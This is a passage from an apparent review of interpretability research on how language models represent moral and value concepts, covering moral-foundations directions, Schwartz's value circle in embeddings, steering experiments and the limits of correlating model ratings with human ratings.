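Many studies look for moral content in features instead of attention heads. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Liga and colleagues used 14 such sets, from seven of their models, and found features in each set that were more active for moral prompts than for neutral ones.

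Most of these features responded to the last word of the prompt. Descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did, even though prompts like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" make little sense. When moral phrases ended in "is" instead, activation fell to between 1 and 33% of its level with "morally".

The features were about four fifths as active with "ethically" as with "morally", half as active with "socially" and a third as active with "logically". When the prompt opened with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is", the features were hardly more active than without any cue. A researcher who compared only moral prompts ending in "morally" with neutral prompts ending in "typically" would have called these features moral.

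The feature sets contain some information about morality. In 12 of the 14 sets, when the prompt included "morally", more features separated moral pairs from other norms than separated one kind of norm from another. Without a cue, this held in only three sets. The features are a poor basis for conclusions about what the models lack, because the sets reproduce very little of what changes between the two versions of a pair.

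### What the models know about the standard

The models can distinguish morality from manners even though the two share attention heads. Liga and colleagues had the models complete "[phrase] is a matter of" after five examples, and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

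Topic could explain some of this, since the moral pairs more often mention subjects such as children and theft. The researchers therefore wrote 23 "twins", in which only the person affected changes. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. The models gave more probability to moral words for the moral twin in 84% of cases. They judged the moral twin more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and significantly less strongly in none.

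To find out whether this information affects verdicts, the researchers used a lens, a method that estimates from a middle layer which words a model is likely to produce later. The lens supplies a direction for moral words. The researchers tested eight models, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer. In seven of them, removing this direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11%. The preference on other norms fell by about half as much or not at all. The moral category therefore has its own effect on moral verdicts, but a smaller one than the ten shared heads have. Larger models may behave differently, but the researchers lacked the resources to fit the lens to them.

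### Why good minus bad loses the standard

A model can have general machinery for judging and separate information about the standard at the same time. In that case, the usual way of building a moral axis will find only the first. Suppose a model represents general goodness along a direction g, and the fact that something is a moral matter along a direction k at right angles to it. A good deed is then g + k, a bad deed is −g + k, a lottery win is g and a lost wallet is −g. Subtracting bad deeds from good ones gives

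(g + k) − (−g + k) = 2g

Good and bad deeds both belong to the moral category, so the category cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The lottery win then projects exactly as far along the "moral" axis as the good deed, even though the model represents the difference between them.

No single direction can give the right scores, so better examples would not fix this. Let G and K be an item's positions along g and k, so that a linear scale has the form aG + bK + c. The lottery win and the lost wallet should both score zero, so a + c = 0 and −a + c = 0, which makes a and c both zero. The score is then bK, which is the same for good and bad deeds. The product G × K gives the right scores: 1 for the good deed, −1 for the bad deed and 0 for the lottery win and the lost wallet. A network's later layers can compute something like a product, which may be why models can rate morality accurately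 in words even though a simple projection does not separate it from luck.

A result from Liga and colleagues fits this account well. They took the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms, which corresponds to k, and added it to the models' hidden states. The models became more likely to call a matter moral, but their approval fell for every kind of pair, not only the moral ones.

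The cosines between moral and other verdicts range from 0.72 to 0.94, so part of the moral verdict may be specifically moral, although noise from the limited number of pairs would also lower the cosines. The directions for care, loyalty and other moral concerns share a component that could be this part, but *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* leaves open whether the component is moral or reflects emotional intensity in general.

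The models represent a theft as a matter of morality. Pleasantness was not among the five standards they could name, so it is unknown whether they similarly represent a warm bath as a matter of pleasure or only as good.

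## One moral dimension or several

The experiments so far treat morality as a single scale from wrong to right. Many psychologists think people have several moral concerns, so an act can be good by one and bad by another. For example, a soldier who reports a comrade's war crime protects future victims but betrays the unit. If models also represent these concerns separately, a single moral axis is an average over them, and an act's position on it depends on which concerns the researcher's examples cover.

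### Five foundations or one kind of harm

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) divides psychologists into monists, who trace all of morality to one value such as justice, and pluralists, who think there are several. The paper takes the pluralist side and compares morality to taste. People everywhere have the same few kinds of taste receptor, but cuisines differ enormously. In the same way, the theory proposes, people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns, called foundations, that each culture develops differently. The original list had five, and Haidt later suggested liberty as a sixth. The violations in this table are invented.

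| Foundation | A violation | Predicted group |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Mocking a stranger who has fallen over | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Cheating at cards for money | Individualizing |
| Liberty | Forbidding an adult sister to leave the house | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Selling a team's plans to its rival | Binding |
| Authority | Shouting down a judge in court | Binding |
| Sanctity | Urinating on a grave | Binding |

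The individualizing foundations are about protecting individuals, and the binding foundations are about holding groups together. This grouping comes mainly from correlations between people's questionnaire answers. Psychologists have discussed honesty as a further candidate foundation, but it is not on the list, so the two main studies below have no separate direction for it.

Graham and colleagues expect the list of moral foundations to change, but they say the theory would have to be rejected if any of four claims proved false: people are born with a "first draft" of morality, culture edits that draft, moral judgements begin as intuitions rather than reasoning, and there is more than one foundation.

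The main rival theory reduces morality to harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) propose that people compare an act with a mental template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. How strongly people condemn the act depends on how much harm they perceive, how far it breaks a norm and how bad it makes them feel. People perceive harm intuitively, so someone who condemns flag burning may see it as hurting the nation. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, supporters of this view say their experiments have "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms". A critical reply on the society's site grants that a single template is a simple theory but questions whether the claims are too good to be true.

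### Five directions tested on Reddit posts

Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for the five original foundations in 14 models for *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers started from a published set of one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini wrote more in the same style, for a total of 1,325, and experts reviewed them. One category contained breaches of mere convention. The direction for care was then

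d = average hidden state for care violations − average hidden state for breaches of convention

and the other four followed the same pattern. Both sides of the subtraction describe misbehaviour, so these directions do not run from wrong to right. They run from acts that are merely odd to acts that violate a particular foundation, which makes them closer to a measure of moral subject matter than to a scale of moral value.

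For the test, the researchers used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The models saw only the text. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts with the label projected further along the matching direction than the non-moral baseline did. The standardised distance between the two sets of scores, in units of the standard deviation within a set, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If both sets are bell-shaped and equally spread, a distance D corresponds to

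AUC = Φ(D / √2)

which gives about 0.55 for the weakest case and 0.69 for the strongest. For loyalty, the median AUC was .56, so a loyalty post outscored a baseline post only slightly more often than a coin toss would predict.

Finding separation in all 35 cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. For each case, Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the greatest separation, chosen only from layers where the labelled posts scored higher. Models have dozens of layers, so at least one will often show some separation by chance. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the labelled posts scored lower in a third of the layers, averaged over the five foundations.

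The sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction suggest that the directions partly track topic. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the features for authority include some that respond to company organisation charts, food safety guidance and job titles such as "assistant professor". None of these involves defying an authority. One of the care features responds strongly to a text about rabbits being eaten alive by maggots. The text describes suffering but no wrongdoer, so the care direction may contain hedonic as well as moral information.

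### Six probes and how much they share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson controlled better for topic. Working from hand-written examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote pairs of sentences similar in length, structure and topic, one with moral content and one neutral. Each of the six foundations had 32 pairs for training a linear probe and eight for testing it. The study used three base models from Ai2, a research institute: the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, and OLMoE, which uses only part of its network for each token.

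The probes distinguished moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly, but each had only 16 test sentences. The more informative result is the angle between the probes' directions. If the models merely detected moral content in general, all six directions would have cosines near 1. If the foundations had nothing in common, the cosines would be near 0. In a middle layer of the smallest model, they ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 and averaged 0.26. Suppose each direction consists of a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length u at right angles to everything else. Then

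cosine = 1 / (1 + u²)

and a cosine of 0.26 gives u ≈ 1.7. The specific part would make up 74% of each direction's squared length.

For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013, so the method does not make any six concepts overlap. But those concepts have little to do with one another, while the foundations are all kinds of moral concern. A fairer comparison would use six related concepts, such as six emotions or six sports, whose directions might also share a component.

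The figure of 0.26 also depends heavily on the method. When the six non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences instead of each having its own matched set, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure.

Noise probably pushes the moral figure down, because each probe had to fit more than 2,000 weights to 64 sentences. If an estimated direction has a cosine of r with the ideal one, and the errors are unrelated, then

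measured cosine = r² × true cosine

With r = 0.7, a true cosine of 0.53 would appear as 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson checked the directions' stability by resampling the training pairs. From the sixth layer onwards, the new directions almost always had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals. But the resampled sets share most of their sentences with the original set, so directions from entirely new sentences would agree less well.

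Reblitz-Richardson compared directions built from 30 of the published vignettes, five per foundation, with directions built from the model-written sentences, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The two sets agreed poorly, with cosines for the same foundation ranging from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Within the model-written set, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method, though at a different layer. A care direction therefore tends to resemble a loyalty direction from the same set of sentences more than a care direction from the other set. Directions built from only five vignettes are noisy, and the shared neutral sentences in this test raise the 0.41. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely much on the exact angles.

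### The predicted groups

Neither study found the individualizing and binding groups. They agree on some of the other relations, even though one measured distances between the scores of Reddit posts and the other measured angles between probes:

| Relation | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | Barely distinct in all 14 models | Closest pair in the middle layer (0.33) |
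| Fairness | Nearer to authority than to care in 12 of 14 models | Nearer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26) in the middle layer |
| Sanctity | Far from the other four in 12 of 14 models | In the same cluster as care in 10 of 16 layers |

Loyalty and authority belong to the same predicted group, so their closeness fits the theory, but the position of fairness does not. Yu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards compliance may bring fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. Instruction tuning cannot fully explain the pattern, since loyalty and authority are also close in the base models.

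Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test of the grouping could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted split had ranked first. In the smallest model it never ranked above fourth, and in the middle layer the average cosine was practically the same within the predicted groups (0.265) as between them (0.260). This is modest evidence against a strong grouping in these models, but a weak one is still possible.

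Moral sentences in these models do not differ mainly by foundation either. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the hidden states without labels, the clusters matched the foundations with a score of at most 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A probe can find the foundations because it is trained on labels for them.

*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) is more favourable to the theory. It reports that several mid-sized models arrange the foundations in a hierarchy consistent with the theory. It also reports that the middle layers predict people's ratings of wrongness, and that the arrangement there resembles patterns of activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the back of the brain. These findings do not necessarily contradict the other results, because a hierarchy can fit the theory in some respects without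 dividing neatly into two groups.

The two groups may not be a good standard for models. Yu and colleagues cite surveys from different cultures in which the foundations often form one network rather than two groups. A model that lacks the predicted groups could therefore still resemble many of the people whose writing it learned from.

### When two foundations conflict

A dilemma might combine the directions of the two foundations involved. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson used 300 model-written dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one for care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. A probe learned to tell the dilemmas for each pair from neutral sentences, and its direction, w, was compared with the plane through the two foundation directions:

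share explained = (length of w's projection onto the plane)² / (length of w)²

On average, 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane through its two foundations at each pair's best layer. The share was 4% for planes through two foundations that the dilemma did not involve, and about 0.1% for random directions. A dilemma's direction therefore partly reflects its foundations, but most of it lies outside their plane.

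Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as a representation of moral conflict itself, but it could equally be style and noise. The dilemmas are small narratives, while the sentences for single foundations are plain statements. Dilemmas and single foundations also tend to form separate clusters, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes largely to this difference in style. Noise is possible because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. Testing stories of the same kind without any conflict would show how much of the 88% has to do with morality.

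### What post-training changes

Both main studies find that the structure is already present in base models, before any post-training. Reblitz-Richardson followed the smallest model through its first 36,000 training steps. The average cosine between foundations rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29, so the foundations first became more alike and then somewhat more distinct.

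Post-training had different effects in different model families. In Llama 3.1 8B it increased the standardised distance for care by 0.35, and in Mistral 7B it increased the distance for sanctity by 0.25. In Qwen2.5 7B all five distances fell, by 0.09 to 0.34. The increases are more convincing than the decreases, because Yu and colleagues compared the models at the layer where the base model had scored highest, and a layer chosen that way will usually score lower in another model.

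Instruction tuning most clearly improved consistency in the Llama 3.1 models. The share of layers that put labelled posts in the wrong order fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model. The other model families changed much less, so the effect may depend on how Meta trains its models.

Post-training may also change whether a model uses moral information it already has. Models often change their verdict on an event when someone describes it in different moral terms. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused*, found that a base model represents this framing but that the representation doesn't affect its judgement. In the instruction-tuned version, the alignment between framing and judgement was 8.4 times larger at the same layer, and the framing did affect the verdict. Liga and colleagues reported a similar result in their study of attention heads, where tuning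 changed the total size of moral effects in small models but hardly changed how the effects were divided among heads. A moral direction in a base model is therefore weak evidence about what drives the verdicts of the chat model built from it.

### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

Yu and colleagues tested whether the foundation directions affect a model's answers by adding each one to the hidden states while the model filled in a moral questionnaire. The questionnaire has separate items for each foundation, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of the direction raised the matching foundation's score and subtracting it lowered the score, with a nearly linear effect.

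The effects were modest. The strongest push, a fifth of a hidden state's typical length, raised the score by about 0.3 points in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and by less than 0.1 in the base version, as estimated from the paper's slopes. Pushes of this size did little damage to general ability. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the researchers checked.

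The test may have been too easy for a count of 68 out of 70 to be strong evidence. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest reliable increase. Small pushes in almost any direction produce nearly linear changes, and a random direction should raise a given score in about half of the layers. Many random directions might therefore have passed the test, and the paper reports no comparison with them.

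The main result also covers only the score that matches the steered direction. If the care direction made a model choose higher numbers for every item, the care score would rise just as it did. This is a realistic possibility, since Lu and colleagues' axis combines approval with a readiness to affirm. A further experiment by Yu and colleagues reduces this concern. They steered models along a direction from authority to care and scored a questionnaire on Schwartz's values in a way that removes a general preference for high numbers. The scores moved as theory predicts in 76% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. However, the models' descriptions of their own politics moved as predicted in only four of 14 models.

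### Why separate directions do not settle the dispute

Yu and colleagues present the separate directions as support for pluralism, although they warn in an appendix against treating the arrangement of foundations as a direct test of the theory. The warning is right, because pluralism and Schein and Gray's theory disagree about why people condemn acts. Schein and Gray can accept that a betrayal differs from a desecrated grave and still claim that people condemn both to the extent that they see harm in them.

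Imagine two models that represent harm and disloyalty along separate directions. Both give a man who secretly cheers for his country's enemy 1 for harm and 4 for disloyalty. They differ only in how they reach a verdict:

first model: wrongness = harm = 1

second model: wrongness = harm + disloyalty = 5

The first model fits the harm theory and the second fits pluralism, but a study of their directions would find no difference. To tell them apart, researchers need to examine the models' moral judgments. They could check whether the loyalty direction still predicts a model's ratings of wrongness after controlling for its ratings of harm. They could also remove the loyalty direction and see whether the model becomes more lenient towards betrayal but not towards cruelty.

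The shared part of the foundation directions is just as ambiguous. A supporter of the harm theory could interpret it as harm, and a pluralist could interpret it as moral relevance, but it might instead reflect emotional intensity.

A better design would vary the moral concern and the verdict independently, with loyal and disloyal acts as well as caring and cruel ones. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) does this for a different attribute, whether a judgment is based on rules or on consequences. In three instruction-tuned models, it finds one direction for the style of reasoning and another for the verdict. Each correlates above .85 with its own attribute and below .06 with the other. The texts are balanced so that neither attribute predicts the other, which makes such a clean separation easier. But the result shows that a study can measure the kind of moral consideration separately from right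 and wrong, which neither of the main studies of foundations did.

Brain data has a similar limitation. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they judged moral vignettes. Judging a violation of any moral foundation engaged regions used to think about other minds more than judging a breach of convention did. Each foundation also had its own distinguishable pattern of activity, much as the directions in models have shared and specific parts. But vignettes about different foundations also describe different things, so some of the distinct patterns may reflect what people were reading about.

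Language models are an especially poor test of the claim that the foundations are innate, by which Graham and colleagues mean "organized in advance of experience". They have no evolutionary history and learn their moral distinctions from text. If a model acquires all five foundations, human writing must contain enough information for it to learn them, but that would be true whether people were born with the foundations or their cultures invented them.

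## Hedonism and benevolence in Schwartz's circle of values

None of the moral foundations concerns pleasure, so they can't be used to compare moral value with hedonic value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values covers both, since it includes hedonism ("pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself"), benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The theory also predicts how these values relate to one another, and researchers have looked for the pattern it predicts in embeddings and hidden states.

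### The circle and its questionnaire

In Schwartz's theory, a value is a goal that guides a person's life across many situations, and the values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, as with hedonism and stimulation (excitement and novelty). Values on opposite sides conflict, as stimulation does with security. The original theory of 1992 had ten values, and Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), proposed a finer division into 19. Most of them belong to four groups:

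| Group | Values | Place on the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Upper right |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Lower right |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Lower left |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Upper left |

Three values lie on borders. Hedonism is between openness to change and self-enhancement, face (protecting one's public image) is between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility is between conservation and self-transcendence.

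The Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures the 19 values with 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. One hedonism item describes a person who thinks it is important to have a good time. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

The human map comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), who analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They correlated the values across people and used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places strongly correlated values close together on a flat map. The order of the 19 values around the map matched the theory exactly.

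### Pleasure and care on the human map

Hedonism lies on the right of the human map, and benevolence and universalism lie at the upper left. If each of the four groups filled a quarter of the circle, the middle of the self-transcendence group would be 135° from hedonism, and humility would be directly opposite hedonism. These angles are rough because the theory specifies only the order of the values. But the map means that people who give pleasure a high priority, relative to their other values, tend to give care for others a lower priority.

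The questionnaire measures priorities, which can conflict simply because time is limited, even if people don't consider pleasure immoral or helping unpleasant. Cooking for friends is both kind and enjoyable, but someone who spends an evening at a sick friend's bedside can't spend it at a party. By the median of the 49 groups' averages, caring for close others ranked first among the 19 values and hedonism ninth, so most groups also gave pleasure a fairly high priority.

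Schwartz's circle cannot serve as the human baseline for measuring entanglement between moral and hedonic scales, because people's ratings of acts on the two scales could correlate positively even when hedonism and benevolence conflict as priorities. The circle can still be used to test whether a model distinguishes pleasure from care when both sound desirable.

### How SQuID produces opposites

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026) tried to recover the circle from the questionnaire's text alone in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. The main obstacle was that raw embeddings of questionnaire items rarely correlate negatively, even when the items express opposed goals, because all 57 items are short English sentences about what is important to someone.

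Hommel and Arslan (2025) had met the same problem with personality questionnaires, and dealt with it by giving their model further training on sentence pairs, with contradictory pairs counted as negative. The method of Pellert's group, Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials (SQuID), needs no training. The full analysis has five steps:

1. Embed the male and female versions of each item and average the two.
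2. Average all 57 items to get a "questionnaire embedding", ȳ, and subtract it from each item, which gives yᵢ − ȳ.
3. Average the three resulting vectors for each value, which leaves 19 vectors.
4. Correlate every pair of these vectors, which gives 171 correlations.
5. Draw a map with MDS and rotate it to match the human map as closely as possible.

The second step is SQuID itself. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, and the first represents what all the items share:

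| Invented item | Embedding | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Have a good time | (5, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Seek excitement | (5, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Be humble | (5, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −1) |
| Follow the rules | (5, −1, −2) | (0, −1, −2) |

The average item is (5, 0, 0). Before this average is subtracted from each item, having a good time has a cosine of .97 with seeking excitement and .67 with being humble, so all the items look similar. After the subtraction, the cosines are .80 and −1.

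Pellert and colleagues treat each number in an embedding as if it were one person's rating of the item. Subtracting the average item embedding from each item's embedding is then the same operation that Schwartz and Cieciuch applied to people's ratings, so the two maps are comparable in this respect.

The subtraction guarantees some negative correlations, however, even among random vectors. The 19 value vectors now add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, the cosines between them must average −1/18, or about −.06. The evidence is therefore in which pairs are negative and how strongly.

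SQuID also removes any tone that the items share. Most of the 57 goals sound desirable, and a common positive tone could make pleasure and care look alike, as it may have done in Leshinskaya and Chakroff's embedding. But subtracting the average removes tone only if the texts have a similar tone. If some texts described murders and others described picnics, the differences in tone would remain.

### Five embedding models and 49 groups of people

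Pellert and colleagues compared five embedding models. The open Linq-Embed-Mistral (7.1 billion parameters) and a closed Gemini model from Google were leaders on a standard benchmark. Jina and KaLM are smaller general models, with about half a billion parameters each. The smallest, mpnet-personality, had extra training on 200,000 pairs of personality items and the correlations between people's answers to them.

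The first measure was Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well the three items for a value agree:

α = (3/2) × (1 − sum of the three items' variances / variance of their total)

Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the items' variances, and 1 if they are identical. The second measure, congruence, is the cosine between the model's coordinates and the human ones along each dimension of the map.

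| Source | Average alpha | Alpha for hedonism | Congruence, dimension 1 | Congruence, dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq | .77 | .72 | .88 | .82 |
| Gemini | .64 | .63 | .72 | .78 |
| Jina | .67 | .69 | .37 | .78 |
| KaLM | .67 | .62 | .61 | .57 |
| mpnet-personality | .57 | .62 | .53 | .26 |
| Random vectors | −.05 | −.04 | – | – |
| People | .70 | .73 | – | – |

For Linq, the 171 correlations between pairs of values correlated at .74 with the human ones, which accounts for 55% of the variance. The paper's full title describes the result as "on par with human data", which is fair for alpha. If anything, the alpha comparison favours people, because Schwartz and Cieciuch calculated their alphas before subtracting each person's average. Someone who rates everything highly will give similar ratings to any three items, which raises alpha.

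The map is less close to the human standard. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each of their 49 groups with the overall map, and congruence averaged .96 on the first dimension and .93 on the second. Every group exceeded .90 on the first dimension, where Linq scored .88. Schwartz and Cieciuch consider two maps not congruent below .85, and on the second dimension only three groups fell below that level, as did Linq at .82. The other four models did worse, so recovering the circle depends heavily on the choice of model.

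### Where hedonism falls on the model map

Linq's map has the same general layout as the human one. The three kinds of universalism lie close together, roughly opposite the two kinds of power, and self-direction lies opposite conformity. However, stimulation is much closer to hedonism than it is on the human map. Similar vocabulary could explain this, since having fun and seeking excitement often appear in the same sentences, even though people may want one much more than the other.

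The general layout suggests that hedonism also lies opposite benevolence and universalism in the model, but the congruence figures are weak evidence for the position of any one value. If the 19 values were evenly spaced around a circle, and a model placed 18 of them perfectly but put hedonism at the centre instead of the far right, congruence on the left–right dimension would still be about .95. Hedonism's correlations with the two kinds of benevolence and three kinds of universalism are better evidence of its position than overall congruence.

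People's value maps also differ in this part of the circle. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, hedonism swapped places with stimulation, and the benevolence values swapped places with the universalism and security values. A model that misplaces stimulation is therefore off by an amount that also separates some groups of people.

### Wording or knowledge of people

A match with the human map could mean that a model has learned which goals people tend to pursue together. But each questionnaire item was written to express one value in the theory, so the items for a value are bound to resemble one another. This resemblance is the most likely reason for the high alphas. In Linq, the three items for protecting nature had an alpha of .92, and grouping sentences about nature requires very little information about people.

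Correlations between different values are more informative. Nothing in the wording of "have a good time" contradicts being humble, so a strong negative correlation between them would have to reflect how people or texts contrast the two. But eight of the 171 pairs consist of two subdivisions of one original value, such as two kinds of power, and similar wording could easily explain their correlations. Repeating the analysis without those pairs would be a simple check.

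Pellert and colleagues' controls test whether the results could be due to chance. Random vectors gave alphas near zero, and in 1,000 attempts they never matched the human map as well as Linq did. Replacing MDS with PCA gave similar clusters but a less circular map. Neither control would detect a model that relied on shared vocabulary, but a comparison with simple word counts or paraphrasing the items would.

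The questionnaire is also freely available online, along with many explanations of the theory, so the models may have learned the circle directly. Pellert and colleagues consider this a minor concern because they did not tell the models what they were trying to reconstruct. That argument isn't convincing, because training on web pages that describe hedonism and stimulation as neighbours could bring the two closer together whatever the prompt contains.

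People's answers depend on wording too. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that in 13 groups, the items about having ambitions and being successful were more closely related than their shared value could explain, which the researchers attribute to the items' similar meaning. Models and people may therefore agree partly because both respond to the same similarities in the text. Hommel and Arslan's model predicted correlations between whole questionnaire scales with an accuracy of .84 from the text of the items. Models can thus predict which answers go together even on questionnaires that aren't based on Schwartz's theory, but their accuracy doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from the meaning of the items and how much from knowledge of people.

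### The circle outside the questionnaire

Two studies of hidden states build their directions without using the questionnaire's items. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) had chat models answer 26,334 real user queries, both with and without an instruction to prioritise one of the ten original values. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. To get a direction for each value, the researchers took the average hidden state of the answers that expressed it and subtracted the average of those that didn't. They did this separately for prompted and unprompted answers, then extracted the part that the two directions shared.

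In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a map of these shared parts matched Schwartz's theory fairly well for the four groups of values (an R² of about .6 to .7) and better than chance for the ten individual values. Memorised questionnaire items are less likely to explain this match. The instructions contained definitions of the values, so the theory's wording still had some influence.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, included a paraphrase test. They used questions with two answers, one expressing a value and one neutral, and covered 20 values (the 19 plus objectivity). For each value they computed a direction by several methods and subtracted the average of all 20 directions, much as SQuID does with items. They then compared the cosines between directions with those of 20 evenly spaced points on a circle. These are the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

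| Source of the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | .22 | .13 |
| Average difference between the two answers | .46 | .24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | .51 | .33 |
| Three methods that optimise the model's answers | .03 to .12 | −.06 to .06 |

The circle is therefore present but faint, and fainter after instruction tuning. The even spacing may make the match look worse than it is, since Schwartz's theory specifies only the order. But the p-value of less than 10⁻¹³ for the best result is far too small, because it was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, when they come from only 20 directions. Pellert and colleagues' confidence interval for their .74 (.66 to .80) is too narrow for the same reason.

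When Abootorabi and colleagues paraphrased every question and answer, the first two methods in the table that compare answers still recovered the circle better than the methods that optimise answers. The result therefore does not depend on particular words, but it could still depend on topic, which paraphrasing preserves. Overlapping labels could also contribute, since a text that expresses both benevolence and universalism makes their directions more alike. On a subset with mostly single labels, the correlations fell but remained significant. The average-difference method also slightly separated the individualizing moral foundations from the binding ones, which neither study in the previous section did.

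Both studies tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. Han and colleagues added the unprompted directions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its scores for the matching values on Schwartz's questionnaires by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale. Abootorabi and colleagues also measured the effect on the other values. With the methods that recovered the circle, steering towards one value tended to make the model choose answers expressing compatible values more often and opposed values less often. The optimised directions changed the target value about as much, but their effects on other values hardly followed the circle. These patterns summarise 380 combinations of values, so they could hold even if steering towards hedonism did not make the model less benevolent.

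## How far human ratings can check a value scale

Human ratings are the standard for most of the scales in the earlier sections, so weaknesses in the ratings limit what a match can establish. A high correlation with good ratings can also mislead. One widely used set of scenarios illustrates both problems.

### A correlation of .95

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gathered 464 moral scenarios from five psychology papers, together with people's average ratings of how moral each act is. The acts range from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. GPT-3.5's ratings of the same scenarios correlated with the human averages at .95. *Value Entanglement* later used these scenarios to check a moral direction inside models, and the scenarios' positions along it also correlated significantly with the human ratings.

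Dillion and colleagues call their result "just one anecdote". They suggest that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that are obvious in a short description, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who root for the opposing team, but the model did not.

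GPT-3.5's ratings account for about 90% of the variance in the human averages. They can still be wrong, since a model that halved every human rating would have a correlation of 1 with the human ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of them. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low.

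One model also used only nine different scores and the other used 16, compared with 57 different human averages. The comparison is a little unfair, because averaging over hundreds of people produces many distinct values even if each person uses only a few, but a model's scores still don't rank acts that are tied.

### Extreme acts and averaged answers

As with BERT's moral direction, extreme acts make a high correlation easier to get. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, and a model's ratings equal the human ones plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.82. The correlation is

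2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.82²) ≈ .95

Among mildly wrong acts, the human ratings might have a standard deviation of only 0.5. With errors of the same size, the correlation falls to

0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.82²) ≈ .52

A high overall correlation can hide a complete failure on mild acts. Imagine 100 severe wrongs with an average human rating of −3.5, 100 mild wrongs with an average of −1 and 100 good deeds with an average of 3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model matches the human ratings exactly on the severe wrongs and good deeds, but flips them around the average for the mild wrongs. If people give arriving late −0.5 and reading a partner's messages −1.5, the model gives them −1.5 and −0.5. Its overall correlation with the human ratings is still about 0.98.

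The differences between the groups contribute 7.17 to the variance, and the differences within them contribute only 0.25. The covariance within groups averages (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.08, so the overall correlation is

(7.17 + 0.08) / (7.17 + 0.25) ≈ .98

Reporting the correlation separately for mild acts would reveal the problem.

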